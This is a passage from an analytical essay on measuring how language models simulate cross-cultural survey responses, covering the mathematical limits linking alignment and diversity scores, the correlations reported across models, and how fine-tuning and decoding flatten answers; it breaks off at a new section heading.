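The number of answers averaged per question can also change the score. In a comparison limited to 26 societies, GPT-5.4 had a size ratio of 0.53 when Eriksson and colleagues averaged five answers, but about 0.64 when they averaged two. The extra diversity was noise that averaging more answers would have removed.

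Even if noise were not a problem, a model with a weak grasp of the pattern could become less accurate by making societies differ more. Let k be the size ratio and r the correlation. If the model gets the average across all societies right, its mean squared error, as a multiple of the real variance between societies, is

error = 1 + k² − 2kr

With GPT-5's average figures, k = 0.49 and r = 0.27, the error is 0.98. Stretching its estimates until they varied as much as people's ratings would make k equal to 1 and leave r unchanged. The size of the differences would then be perfect, but the error would rise to 1.46. Giving every society the same rating would result in an error of 1.00, hardly worse than GPT-5's own estimates. The error is lowest when k equals r. GPT-5's differences between societies are therefore too small compared with the real ones, but too large for how little it knows about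 them. (This calculation treats the averages as if they came from one scenario. GPT-5 does better than this on kissing and worse on talking.)

Some models exaggerate differences between groups. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) gave four models the profiles of more than 10,000 respondents to a European Union survey about artificial intelligence. They divided the standard deviation of the averages for simulated age or education groups by the standard deviation for the real groups. A ratio above 1 means the model exaggerated the differences.

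| Model | General attitudes, by age | General attitudes, by education | Uses at work, by age | Uses at work, by education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.41 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.56 | 1.49 | 0.57 | 2.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.08 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 2.82 |

The models ranked the groups almost perfectly on general attitudes, with correlations of at least 0.97, but Grok made the differences between education groups more than three times too large. On specific uses of AI at work, every model exaggerated differences between education groups and understated those between age groups.

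D'Ecclesiis and colleagues report only correlations for the 27 countries in the survey, ranging from 0.19 to 0.73 depending on the model and topic. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so these figures can't show whether the models exaggerated differences between countries too. Chen and colleagues found political gaps that were two to four times too wide, but those were also between groups within one country.

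There is some evidence of exaggeration for particular countries. When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to answer as a Russian, it greatly overstated Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried adults. This error would exaggerate the difference between Russia and more permissive countries, unless the model made a similar error for them.

A model can exaggerate the diversity between countries by losing diversity within them, for example by giving everyone in a country that country's most common answer. In the invented survey, such a model would have a soft-accuracy dissimilarity of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for people. After subtracting same-country disagreement, the model would still score 0.67, but people would score 0.18.

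A model should match the human level of diversity as closely as possible, so scores above or below that level are both errors. Averaging can hide these errors. Claude's ratios for uses at work, 0.61 by age and 1.33 by education, average 0.97. That is almost the human level of 1, although the model understated differences by age by 39% and exaggerated differences by education by 33%.

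## How far the two scores constrain each other by definition

A perfectly aligned model must have the same diversity score as humans, but Xu and colleagues note that this implies nothing about how the two scores are related at lower levels of alignment. We can use the formulas to calculate how much the diversity score of a less aligned model can vary.

### The limit from the triangle inequality

Xu and colleagues use Euclidean distance for both scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with an alignment score of 0.9 when answering as a Brazilian is 0.1 away from the Brazilian reference. Here, the model's "error for Brazil" means this distance.

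According to the triangle inequality, a direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. One detour from the model's Brazilian answers to its Chinese answers goes through the real Brazilian answers and then the real Chinese ones, so

model's distance ≤ error for Brazil + human distance + error for China

The same argument, starting from the real answers, gives

human distance ≤ error for Brazil + model's distance + error for China

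The model's distance and the human distance therefore can't differ by more than the two errors combined. Averaging over all pairs of cultures gives

|D − H| ≤ 2(1 − A)

where D is the system's diversity, H is human diversity and A is the mean alignment. The table shows what this allows for a system of five cultures when H is 0.44.

| Alignment | Lowest possible diversity | Highest possible diversity |
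|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 0.78 or less | 0 | 0.77 |

Only an alignment above 0.78 rules out a system that gives every culture the same answers. (The ceiling of 0.77 has a different cause. On any question, at most six of the ten pairs among five respondents can choose opposite ends of the scale, so diversity can't exceed √0.6.)

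The same bound holds for other diversity and alignment scores if both use a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The earth mover's distance and the Jensen–Shannon distance obey it, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) doesn't. One minus soft accuracy also obeys it, so the bound applies to Zhang and colleagues' scores. Their human diversity is 0.379, so the bound rules out zero model diversity only when alignment exceeds 0.81. Their best fine-tuned Mistral model reached an alignment of about 0.70.

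### Three artificial systems

The bound gives outer limits, which a real system may not be able to reach. Three artificial systems show what is possible with five cultures, assuming that every pair of cultures is 44 points apart (the human average on a scale from 0 to 100) and that answers can fall between two options.

| System | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Every culture gets its own true answers | 100 | 44 |
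| Every culture gets the average of the five cultures' answers | 72 | 0 |
| Every culture gets another culture's true answers | 56 | 44 |

The 72 comes from a geometric identity. If N points are all at a distance H from each other, each is H × √((N − 1)/2N) from their average. For five cultures this distance is 44 × √0.4, or about 28, which leaves an alignment of 72. No other single set of answers would give a higher alignment, so when the distances are equal, an alignment of 73 requires some diversity.

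The third system still contains the same five sets of answers, so diversity doesn't change. Each culture's error is 44, the distance between it and the culture whose answers it received.

The first and third systems have the same diversity, but their alignment differs by 44 points. The second has no diversity but is better aligned than the third. Xu and colleagues use a system like the second to illustrate how alignment can be high while diversity is low.

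Real cultures aren't equally far apart. In the same five-country data, the four links of the minimum spanning tree average 39.4, so the other six distances must average 47.2. Both figures would fit if New Zealand were about 63 from each of the other four countries and those four were about 32 from each other. The average answer would still score 72. In the third system, alignment would depend on which cultures exchanged answers, but it would still average 56 over all possible exchanges.

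Having to choose whole options has a slightly larger effect, because an average of 2.4 on a four-point scale must be rounded to 2. If every question had four options, rounding would lower the second system's alignment to about 71. The effect would be negligible on ten-point questions, but if every question were yes/no, alignment would fall to between 64 and 69.

### What different errors do to diversity

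Whether the two scores rise together depends on what a model gets wrong. Suppose its only error is to place every culture halfway between its true position and the average. Alignment is then 86 and diversity 22, and correcting the error raises both, bringing diversity to 44. If the model instead shifts every culture's answers by the same amount in the same direction, for example by making them all slightly too secular, alignment falls but diversity stays at 44.

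Errors that are unrelated to each other and to the real differences push the answers for different cultures further apart, on average, so diversity would rise above 44 as alignment fell. None of the 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested had a diversity score above 36.1, so their errors can't be mainly of this type and must, on balance, pull the answers closer together.

Actual alignment scores are far from the range where the bound matters. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) used the same formula with majority answers to 260 World Values Survey questions. With a simple country prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's alignment averaged 66.2 across 18 countries, from 60.1 for Kenya to 73.2 for Canada. The paper's best combination of prompting and fine-tuning reached 69.1.

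Four of the five cultures in the artificial systems were among the 18 countries, and Llama's average alignment for those four was 64.5. That is higher than a system would score by giving each culture another's answers, but lower than it would score by giving all of them the average answer. It is about the same as the score for giving every culture the true answers of one of the five (65, with a diversity of 0). The comparison is approximate because the question sets differ and the model is from 2024. The average answer is also a demanding standard, since calculating it requires the survey results that the model is supposed to predict. Still, a system with an alignment in the 60s could have any diversity score, including zero.

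### When the reference is a single person

The artificial systems use one reference answer per culture, which a model could match exactly. Zhang and colleagues compare each answer with one real respondent's, which a persona rarely contains enough information to predict. This unpredictability can create a trade-off between the scores, regardless of how models work.

Suppose that in each of two countries, 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and that people's answers are unrelated to their personas. If a model answers yes with probability q, its alignment is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). Its diversity score, the probability that two of its simulated people disagree, is 2q(1 − q).

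| How often the model answers yes | Alignment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 60%, as people do | 52 | 48 |
| 80% | 56 | 32 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 |

The human diversity score is 48. The model that reproduces it scores 52 on alignment, while a model that always gives the majority answer scores 60 and has no diversity. Anyone who selected or trained models for alignment alone would end up with the majority-answer model.

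However, the two countries in this example don't differ, so subtracting same-country disagreement would leave a diversity of 0 in every row. A model can therefore improve its alignment and lose all its measured diversity without losing any difference between cultures.

The result is very different if the countries have opposite majorities. Suppose 60% of people answer yes in one country and 40% in the other. A model that always gives each country's majority answer again scores 60 on alignment, but its diversity is 100, because its simulated people from different countries always disagree. A faithful model would score 52 on both, and human diversity is also 52. Exaggerating the differences between the countries therefore raises alignment in this case, while giving both countries the same answer lowers it to 50.

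Scoring a model against single respondents rewards it for varying its answers less within each country, but not for giving the same answer for countries whose most common answers differ. The effect on the diversity score depends on how often countries share their most common answer.

Ziaei's results show how much the country can matter. Using one answer per question for all 12 countries matched only 52.6% of respondents, compared with 63.2% for each country's most common answer. Collapsing the countries into one would thus cost more than ten percentage points, even though both rules remove all variety within countries. GPT-4o, which had each respondent's profile, scored 52.8%, so it did no better than the rule that ignored country. (Both rules were scored on the data that supplied their answers.)

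### When the trade-off disappears

The trade-off in the 60/40 example exists only because the model can't predict who will answer yes. Suppose each persona includes a trait that divides both countries into two equal groups, and that 90% of one group and 30% of the other answer yes, so the overall share is still 60%. A model that always answers yes for the first group and no for the second has an alignment of 80, which is 20 points higher than that of a model that answers yes for everyone. Its diversity is 50, close to the human 48.

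Actual personas are much less informative. Ziaei grouped World Values Survey respondents who were close in age and matched exactly on country, sex, religion, trust, civic activity and two broad value dimensions. A predictor that always gave each group's average answer would keep only about 31% of the standard deviation among people in a country, or roughly a tenth of the variance. This leaves plenty of room for a trade-off.

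Ziaei also observed one in GPT-4o. In a smaller test with 2,130 pairs of respondents and questions, he compared three prompts:

| Prompt | Exact matches | Spread compared with people's | Earth mover's distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as this person | 51.2% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Answer as one randomly drawn person with this profile | 45.2% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| State a probability for each option, then sample from them | 39.5% | 1.34 | 0.57 |

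The third prompt gave the fewest exact matches but came closest to the human distribution. The test measures spread within countries, with 1 as the human level, so it concerns diversity within cultures.

The loss of accuracy is due partly to the score and partly to GPT-4o's stated probabilities, which were often too spread out. People largely agree on the importance of family, but the simulated answers to that question had twice the human standard deviation. But the third prompt almost exactly reproduced the human spread on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, a question on which the first prompt had produced no variation.

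Distribution scores also remove the trade-off, because only the full human distribution gets a perfect score. In the original 60/40 example, the best-aligned model would then have the human level of diversity. To find out whether alignment and diversity conflict, researchers should therefore check whether the conflict remains with a distribution score.

### Replacing the country name

A model can still get fairly high distribution scores when the country named has little effect on its answers. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by naming the wrong country.

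They used 259 World Values Survey questions and the 65 countries with more than 1,000 respondents. Their prompt listed the answer options and asked how someone from a given country would answer. They then compared the model's first-token probabilities with the shares of people who chose each option.

A control condition replaced the country in the prompt with another chosen at random, but still scored the answer against the original country. This is a practical version of the third artificial system. The table gives the average of 1 − JSD over five test sets, before any fine-tuning.

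| Model | Correct country | Random country | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.001 |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.751 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.014 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.650 | −0.002 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.712 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.010 |

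Naming the correct country hardly improved the scores, and one model scored slightly higher with the wrong country. Nearly all of each model's score came from a general estimate of how people answer the question, which the model could have used for any country.

The losses are a little less negligible than they look, because JSD is small even when countries differ moderately. If 50% of people say yes in one country and 70% in another, a model that reproduced both distributions perfectly would lose only 0.03 when the names were switched. For Brazil and China on the trust question, it would lose 0.28. Llama 3 8B Instruct's loss of 0.014 could therefore reflect some real differences between countries, but the losses of 0.001 could reflect very little. All seven models lost more from the switch after fine-tuning, so the test can also detect improvement.

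A small loss can occur with low or high diversity. A model may give every country the same answer, so the name makes no difference. Or it may vary its answers in ways that don't match the real differences between countries, so a wrong name does about as well as the right one. The two Llama models seem to illustrate both possibilities. Cao and colleagues found that the base model's answers were highly uniform across countries, while the Instruct model's varied more. Yet the Instruct model had a much lower alignment score and lost little when the country name was switched.

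These models are small and date from 2025 or earlier. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* includes a similar comparison for newer ones. Its baseline is the model's answer to the English question with no country named. This answer is the same for every country, so its diversity is zero. For GPT-5.4, the baseline's average distance from the human distributions was 0.343, compared with 0.270 when the prompt asked for a forecast about the country. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the distances were 0.312 and 0.293.

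Answers with no diversity at all still scored 66 on alignment for GPT-5.4 and 69 for Claude, while country-specific forecasts scored 73 and 71. Tailoring the forecasts to each country therefore reduced the distance from people's answers by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and by only 6% for Claude. Neither model could have reduced that distance to zero, because a single answer always differs from the answers of some people in a divided country.

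## Testing for a correlation across models

At the alignment levels of current models, almost any diversity score is mathematically possible. Researchers therefore have to score several models on both properties and calculate the correlation to find out whether diversity tends to rise or fall with alignment. Published results range from almost no correlation to a very strong negative one.

### The reported results

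In June 2026, Xu and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.12 between diversity and alignment across 18 models. The correlation was also weak when they used structural instead of pairwise diversity. In September, Zhang and colleagues, from the same laboratory at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, reported −0.909 across six small open models. They then fine-tuned each model on survey answers from 14 countries and, separately, on the same data without the United States and Australia. Across the fine-tuned models, the correlation was weaker and not statistically significant.

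| Models | Number | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 18 | −0.12 | −0.56 to 0.37 |
| Zhang and colleagues, before cultural fine-tuning | 6 | −0.909 | −0.99 to −0.37 |
| Fine-tuned on all 14 countries | 6 | −0.614 | −0.95 to 0.39 |
| Fine-tuned without the US and Australia | 6 | −0.536 | −0.94 to 0.49 |

Xu and colleagues calculated the first interval, and the other three follow from the same method, the Fisher transformation. It converts a correlation r into

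z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For −0.909 and six models, z is −1.52 and the standard error is 0.58. The interval for z runs from −2.65 to −0.39, which corresponds to correlations from −0.99 to −0.37. The approximation is rough with so few models.

An earlier study by Cao and colleagues observed "no consistent correlation" between how much a model's answers differed across countries and how accurate they were, but gave no coefficient. It tested the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, before and after fine-tuning, on political questions left out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, the Instruct version was more diverse but less accurate than the base version. Fine-tuning made both more accurate, but diversity rose slightly in the base version and fell in the Instruct version. Four results from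 one model family are too few to estimate a correlation, though they show that the two scores don't always move in opposite directions.

### An aligned model and a diverse one

To show what alignment scores can miss, Xu and colleagues looked more closely at two of their 18 models. xAI's Grok 3 had high alignment but a diversity score of only 25.2, compared with 44.1 for people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest diversity score, 36.1, but lower alignment.

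For each question, the researchers calculated the average distance between the five simulated respondents' answers and the average similarity between those answers and people's. Grok 3's answers were more often close to people's but also close to each other. Gemini's answers more often differed from each other and matched people's less well.

Answers that are accurate and similar aren't necessarily a sign of flattening, because people in the five countries may agree on a question too.

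Grok 3 is more aligned and less diverse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so on their own these two cases suggest a negative correlation rather than no correlation. The overall correlation is close to zero only because other models don't follow that pattern.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) also found that an accurate model can flatten differences between countries. The study tested nine open models on 160 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries, and GLM-4-9B was the most accurate on average. But when asked how much people trust their family, GLM-4-9B put "trust completely" at around 40% for both the United States and Iraq. The real shares were about 60% and over 95%. On more than half of all the questions, its answers for Iraq were closer to Americans' answers than to Iraqis'.

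### Could chance explain the gap?

The intervals for −0.12 and −0.909 overlap between −0.56 and −0.37, so a true correlation of about −0.45 would be compatible with either result. But both studies would then have to be wrong in opposite directions, which is less likely than either error alone. A direct test compares the two values of z:

(−1.52 + 0.12) / √(1/15 + 1/3) = −2.2

If the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. So chance alone is a fairly poor explanation, if the models are independent of each other.

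The models probably aren't independent observations. Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so a second Llama model adds less information than a model from another developer would. The six models in Zhang and colleagues' study come from four families (two Llama models, two Qwen models, Gemma 2 and Mistral). If each family counted as only one observation, the confidence interval for the correlation of −0.909 would run from almost −1 to 0.41, and the test statistic for the difference would be −1.4 instead of −2.2. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

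That is an extreme assumption, since models within a family can differ a lot. Qwen 2.5 had a diversity score of 31.2 and Qwen 3 had 21.3, a gap nearly three-quarters as wide as the full range of the six models. The 18 models in Xu and colleagues' study come from six families of three. The intraclass correlation of their diversity scores is about 0.26, where 0 means that family makes no difference and 1 means that all models in a family have the same score. Even if alignment depended entirely on family, the 18 models would provide about as much information on the correlation as 12 unrelated ones. The interval around the correlation of −0.12 would then widen to between −0.65 and 0.49.

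The gap between the studies is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the two coefficients suggest.

### How the two studies differ

Zhang and colleagues selected 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Russia, Uruguay and the United States. For each of these 1,120 people, they wrote an English persona prompt that gave the person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. In the prompt, they also told the model that others would read its choice and that it should try to convince them the persona had made it.

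The model then answered 31 questions, each in three wordings, and the researchers compared its answers with those of the real people on whom the personas were based.

| | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 18 commercial and larger open models | 6 open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters |
| Countries | 5 | 14 |
| Simulated people per country | 1 | 80 |
| Questions | 223 | 31 |
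| Prompt | Country prompt | Persona prompt |
| Human reference | Majority answer | Single respondents |
| Similarity measure | Based on squared differences | Soft accuracy |
| Decoding | Sampling | Greedy |

With so many differences, the two results can't isolate the effect of any one of them, but some explanations are more plausible than others.

The human reference is the strongest candidate, because a score based on single respondents penalises variation that the model can't match to the right people. Suppose six models are tested on the earlier example of two countries where 60% of people answer yes. The models ignore both the country and the persona, and say yes 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. Their alignment and diversity scores have a correlation of −0.96, although none of the models distinguishes between the countries.

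The six real models seem to vary their answers in ways that don't match people's. Before cultural fine-tuning, they chose the most common human answer 38.5% to 41.6% of the time, while people chose it 50% of the time. But how often a model chose that answer was almost uncorrelated with its diversity (0.08 across the six models). If the reference explains the result, the less diverse models probably gained alignment by giving answers near the middle of the scale, which get partial credit under soft accuracy.

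Xu and colleagues measure alignment against majority answers, so their score doesn't penalise a model for failing to predict individuals and lacks this trade-off. Random variation still lowers the score, but a model that gives each country's typical answer can get a perfect score without losing any diversity.

The two studies' models covered almost the same range of diversity, so a narrower range is unlikely to have weakened one study's correlation relative to the other's. In both studies, the least diverse model reached 46% of the human score and the most diverse reached 82%. The standard deviations were also similar, at 4.3 points for the 18 models and 4.8 for the six.

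**Decoding.** Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes sampling noise and may have made the relation easier to see. But noise can't plausibly explain the whole gap. It would have to make up about 87% of the variance in both scores to weaken a true correlation of −0.909 to −0.12. Models from the same family would then hardly resemble each other, but all three Gemini models were among the six most diverse of the 18.

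**Model size.** Small models may have learned little about how countries differ, so more of the variation in their answers could be error. Among such models, greater diversity would usually mean lower alignment. Larger models may get more of the differences right, so greater diversity could improve alignment about as much as it reduces it.

Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 appear in both studies at different sizes, and their diversity rankings differ. In the study of 18 models, Llama 3.1 was the most diverse of the three, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was the least diverse of all 18. In the study of six small models, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was the most diverse of all six, and Llama 3.1 was more diverse than Qwen 3. Either size has a large effect on diversity, or the two diversity scores measure rather different things.

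**Questions.** The second possibility is quite likely. The 31 questions are mostly about trust, confidence in organisations, immigration and politics. None is about whether behaviour such as divorce or abortion is justifiable, but such questions, with their ten-point scales, strongly influence Xu and colleagues' scores. A model could easily vary more than others on moral questions and less on questions about trust.

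The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to give the same models both sets of prompts and questions. Researchers could also rescore the existing answers from the persona prompts by comparing each country's simulated answers with its full distribution of human answers and subtracting same-country disagreement from the diversity score. If the −0.909 correlation comes mainly from the human reference, this rescoring should weaken it considerably.

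### Why a correlation near zero doesn't show independence

Xu and colleagues conclude that their data provide no clear evidence of a monotonic relation, which is a fair description. But their abstract calls the two scores "largely uncorrelated", and 18 models are too few to establish that. The interval includes a correlation of −0.5, at which one score would account for a quarter of the variance in the other.

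A study of this size would also miss many real correlations. If the true correlation were −0.3, a test on 18 models would give a statistically significant result only about 22% of the time, and if it were −0.5, about 57% of the time. The chance reaches 80%, a common target for statistical power, only for correlations of about 0.62 or stronger in either direction.

The number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

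n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

where z is the Fisher transformation of r. For a correlation of 0.3, z is 0.31 and n is 85. For 0.5, n is about 29. These figures assume unrelated models, so a study with several models from each developer could need more.

To show that a correlation is negligible, rather than to detect one, researchers would first have to decide what counts as negligible. If they chose anything between −0.3 and 0.3, they would need at least 44 models for the whole 95% confidence interval to fall within those limits, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero. For limits of −0.1 and 0.1, they would need nearly 400.

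Noise makes the estimate harder still to interpret. Random errors that are unrelated between the two scores weaken their correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of alignment × reliability of diversity)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that comes from real differences between models. If both scores had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as −0.24, and if both had a reliability of 0.5, it would appear as −0.15.

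But sampling noise affects both scores, so it can also create a negative correlation. Random variation moves a model's answers away from each other and, on average, away from people's. For example, two models with the same average answers might both score 30 on diversity and 65 on alignment without noise. Random errors add up in squares, so if the models' noise floors were 4.6 and 15.2, the lowest and highest that Xu and colleagues measured, the first would score about 30.4 on diversity and 64.9 on alignment, and the second 33.6 and 63.4. The noisier model would appear more diverse and less aligned, although both had learned the same things about the cultures.

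The 18 models also didn't all use the same temperature. The true correlation could therefore be more negative than −0.12 if the errors are mostly unrelated, or closer to zero or even positive if some models answer more randomly than others.

### Why pooling answers a different question

Zhang and colleagues also calculated correlations after pooling results from six models, each tested before cultural fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on all countries, and after fine-tuning without the United States and Australia. The correlation was −0.927 across all 18 results. It was −0.957 for the original models pooled with those fine-tuned on all countries, and −0.928 for the original models pooled with those fine-tuned without the United States and Australia. For the two fine-tuned groups alone, it weakened to −0.471 and was not significant (p = 0.122).

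The pooled correlations are strong mainly because the original models form one cluster, with higher diversity and lower alignment, and the fine-tuned models form another. The average diversity score was 23.8 before fine-tuning and 6.7 and 5.3 after the two kinds of fine-tuning. These differences account for 86% of the variance in diversity across the 18 results. If the same were true of alignment, pooling would produce a correlation of about −0.86 even if the two scores were uncorrelated within each group.

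A pooled correlation therefore mostly shows that fine-tuning moved the scores in opposite directions. It doesn't help someone use alignment scores to predict which of several off-the-shelf models is the most diverse. The 18 results also aren't independent, since each model appears three times, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 overstates the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the trade-off primarily to fine-tuning, not to a stable relation between models, because the correlation was not significant within either fine-tuned group.

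However, with six models, a correlation is significant only if it is stronger than 0.81 in either direction. Correlations of −0.614 and −0.536 are fairly strong but not significant, and they don't show that the relation disappeared. The models' diversity scores were also more similar after fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points after training on all countries, compared with 4.8 before. This narrower range alone would weaken a correlation of −0.91 to about −0.76. The data are compatible with a negative relation that persisted, weakened or vanished after fine-tuning.

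### Countries with more internal disagreement

Alignment could also be related to diversity among people if countries whose people disagree more were harder for models to simulate. A model's alignment score would then depend partly on which countries a study included. Jian and colleagues tested for this relationship by comparing countries instead of models.

They divided each country's respondents into groups by two traits at a time, such as women aged 18 to 24. For each question, they measured the JSD between each group's answers and the average for comparable groups in the same country. A country's heterogeneity score is the average of these divergences. They then calculated the rank correlation across the 59 countries between heterogeneity and a model's accuracy, again measured as 1 − JSD.

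| Setting | Models | Countries | Median correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile only | 9 | 59 | 0.132 | −0.402 to 0.231 |
| Prompt in the local language | 8 | 27 | 0.183 | −0.140 to 0.311 |
| With survey answers to related questions | 9 | 59 | −0.042 | −0.386 to 0.132 |
| After further training in a local language | 6 | 12 | −0.476 | Not reported |
| After training on preference data | 5 | 59 | 0.075 | −0.327 to 0.174 |

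More heterogeneous countries weren't consistently harder to simulate. In the basic setting, seven of the nine models had a correlation of zero or above. At least one model was an exception. Its correlation of −0.402 across 59 countries is unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for nine tests. The stronger correlation of −0.476 is based on only 12 countries, too few to rule out a true correlation of zero.

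The heterogeneity score measures only differences between demographic groups. If every group in a country split evenly between yes and no, the country's score would be zero, although two people chosen at random would disagree half the time. The result therefore shows that differences between groups, such as young women and older men, don't consistently make a country harder to simulate, but it leaves open whether disagreement within those groups does.

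The choice of accuracy score can also affect the correlation. If the score counts exact matches with individual respondents, a model that can't tell them apart can score no higher than the share who gave the most common answer. 1 − JSD doesn't have this limit. The limit is lower for more divided countries, which makes them harder to simulate by construction, so a study that used such a score could find a negative correlation in the same data.

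## What training does to the two scores

To see how a change in training affects a model's scores, researchers have to measure the same model before and after the change, because correlations between models can't show this. Zhang and colleagues did this with six small open models and found that fine-tuning on survey answers raised alignment and lowered diversity in all of them. Part of that drop in diversity may come from how they extracted the models' answers, and other kinds of training have had different effects.

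### Fine-tuning on individual answers

For training, Zhang and colleagues chose 20 respondents from each of the 14 countries, none of whom were used for evaluation. Each of the 24,324 examples paired a persona prompt and a question with the respondent's answer. The second training set, which excluded the United States and Australia, had 20,643 examples. Evaluation used the same questions as training, so only the respondents were new.

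Alignment gains ranged from 1.7 points for Gemma 2 to 11.9 for Mistral. The table shows the diversity scores and the average number of different options each model chose per question.

| Model | Diversity before | Trained on all 14 countries | Trained without US and Australia | Options used before | All 14 countries | Without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
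| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 2.64 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.66 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| People | 37.9 | | | 3.61 | | |

Even before fine-tuning, the models used fewer answer options than people do. After fine-tuning, most of them gave the same answer to a question for nearly all the people they simulated. This is unlikely to be because the training data had too many Western respondents, since leaving out the United States and Australia lowered diversity even further in four of the six models.

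Zhang and colleagues interpret these scores as a probability of over 90% that two simulated people from different countries give identical answers. This interpretation is right for yes/no questions, but with more options, soft accuracy gives partial credit for answers that are close but not identical. On a four-option question, a diversity score of 10 could mean that 30% of pairs give answers one step apart.

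Alignment didn't improve for every group. For the Nigerian group that the models matched least well, Qwen 2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6. All six models got worse for this group with the smaller training set, but three improved after training on all 14 countries. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe such losses as affecting all model families. Looking only at the worst-scoring group may also exaggerate the harm to Nigerian respondents in general.

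### Why the answers converged

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models favored the majority's answers. The share of answers that matched the most common human one rose from about 40% before fine-tuning to between 46% and 58% after it, and nine of the 12 fine-tuned models exceeded the human rate of 50%.

A rate near 50% is weak evidence of anchoring, because a model that always chose the most common human answer would score 100%. If a model gives almost everyone the same answer, a rate near 50% means that its answer matched the most common one on only about half of the questions. On attendance at religious services, for example, the fine-tuned models mostly favoured the option that 39% of people chose, but Qwen 3, trained without data from the United States and Australia, favoured one that only 6% chose.

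The models also did not simply find the answers that maximise soft accuracy. In the earlier example of trust in people of another nationality, nearly all of them settled on an answer that scores about five points less than the most common answer among people.

Another possible cause is greedy decoding. Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the answer in the training data. Averaged over many people with the same persona, the penalty is

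loss = −Σ P(i) log Q(i)

where P(i) is the share of people who chose option i and Q(i) is the model's probability for it. The loss is lowest when Q equals P. (Ziaei writes that this loss drives predictions towards the average answer, but that is the optimum for squared error.) A model trained on enough individual answers should therefore learn how divided people are, even though each example contains only one answer.

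Greedy decoding would hide that knowledge. Suppose a fine-tuned model has learned that about 54% of people trust other nationalities somewhat, 27% not very much, 15% not at all and 4% completely, and that the persona makes little difference. Even if its probabilities are exactly right, greedy decoding would give every persona the answer "trust somewhat", for a diversity score of 0, while sampling from the same probabilities would give a score of 27.

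Greedy decoding may exaggerate the loss of diversity, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. A model that had learned how the 14 countries differ would change its most probable answer wherever the countries' most common answers differ. The models that used barely more than one option per question hardly ever did this, so they also seem to have become insensitive to the country in the prompt.

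Ziaei tested the effect of decoding on two other models fine-tuned on World Values Survey answers. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of answers in one model and 7.1% in the other. The spread of answers within countries, as a share of the human spread, rose from 0.50 to 0.51 and from 0.62 to 0.65. These models evidently put most of their probability on a single answer, so greedy decoding understated their spread only slightly.

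But Ziaei had trained them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another and is more likely to produce such certainty. The temperature test didn't include Ziaei's supervised fine-tuned model, which is closer to those of Zhang and colleagues. Even with greedy decoding, that model's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, while its spread fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Ziaei's personas described people's values, trust and religion as well as their demographic traits, which may have led the model to vary its answers more.

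Rerunning the six models with sampling, or comparing their probabilities for different countries, would show how much of the loss is due to decoding.

### The low-rank hypothesis

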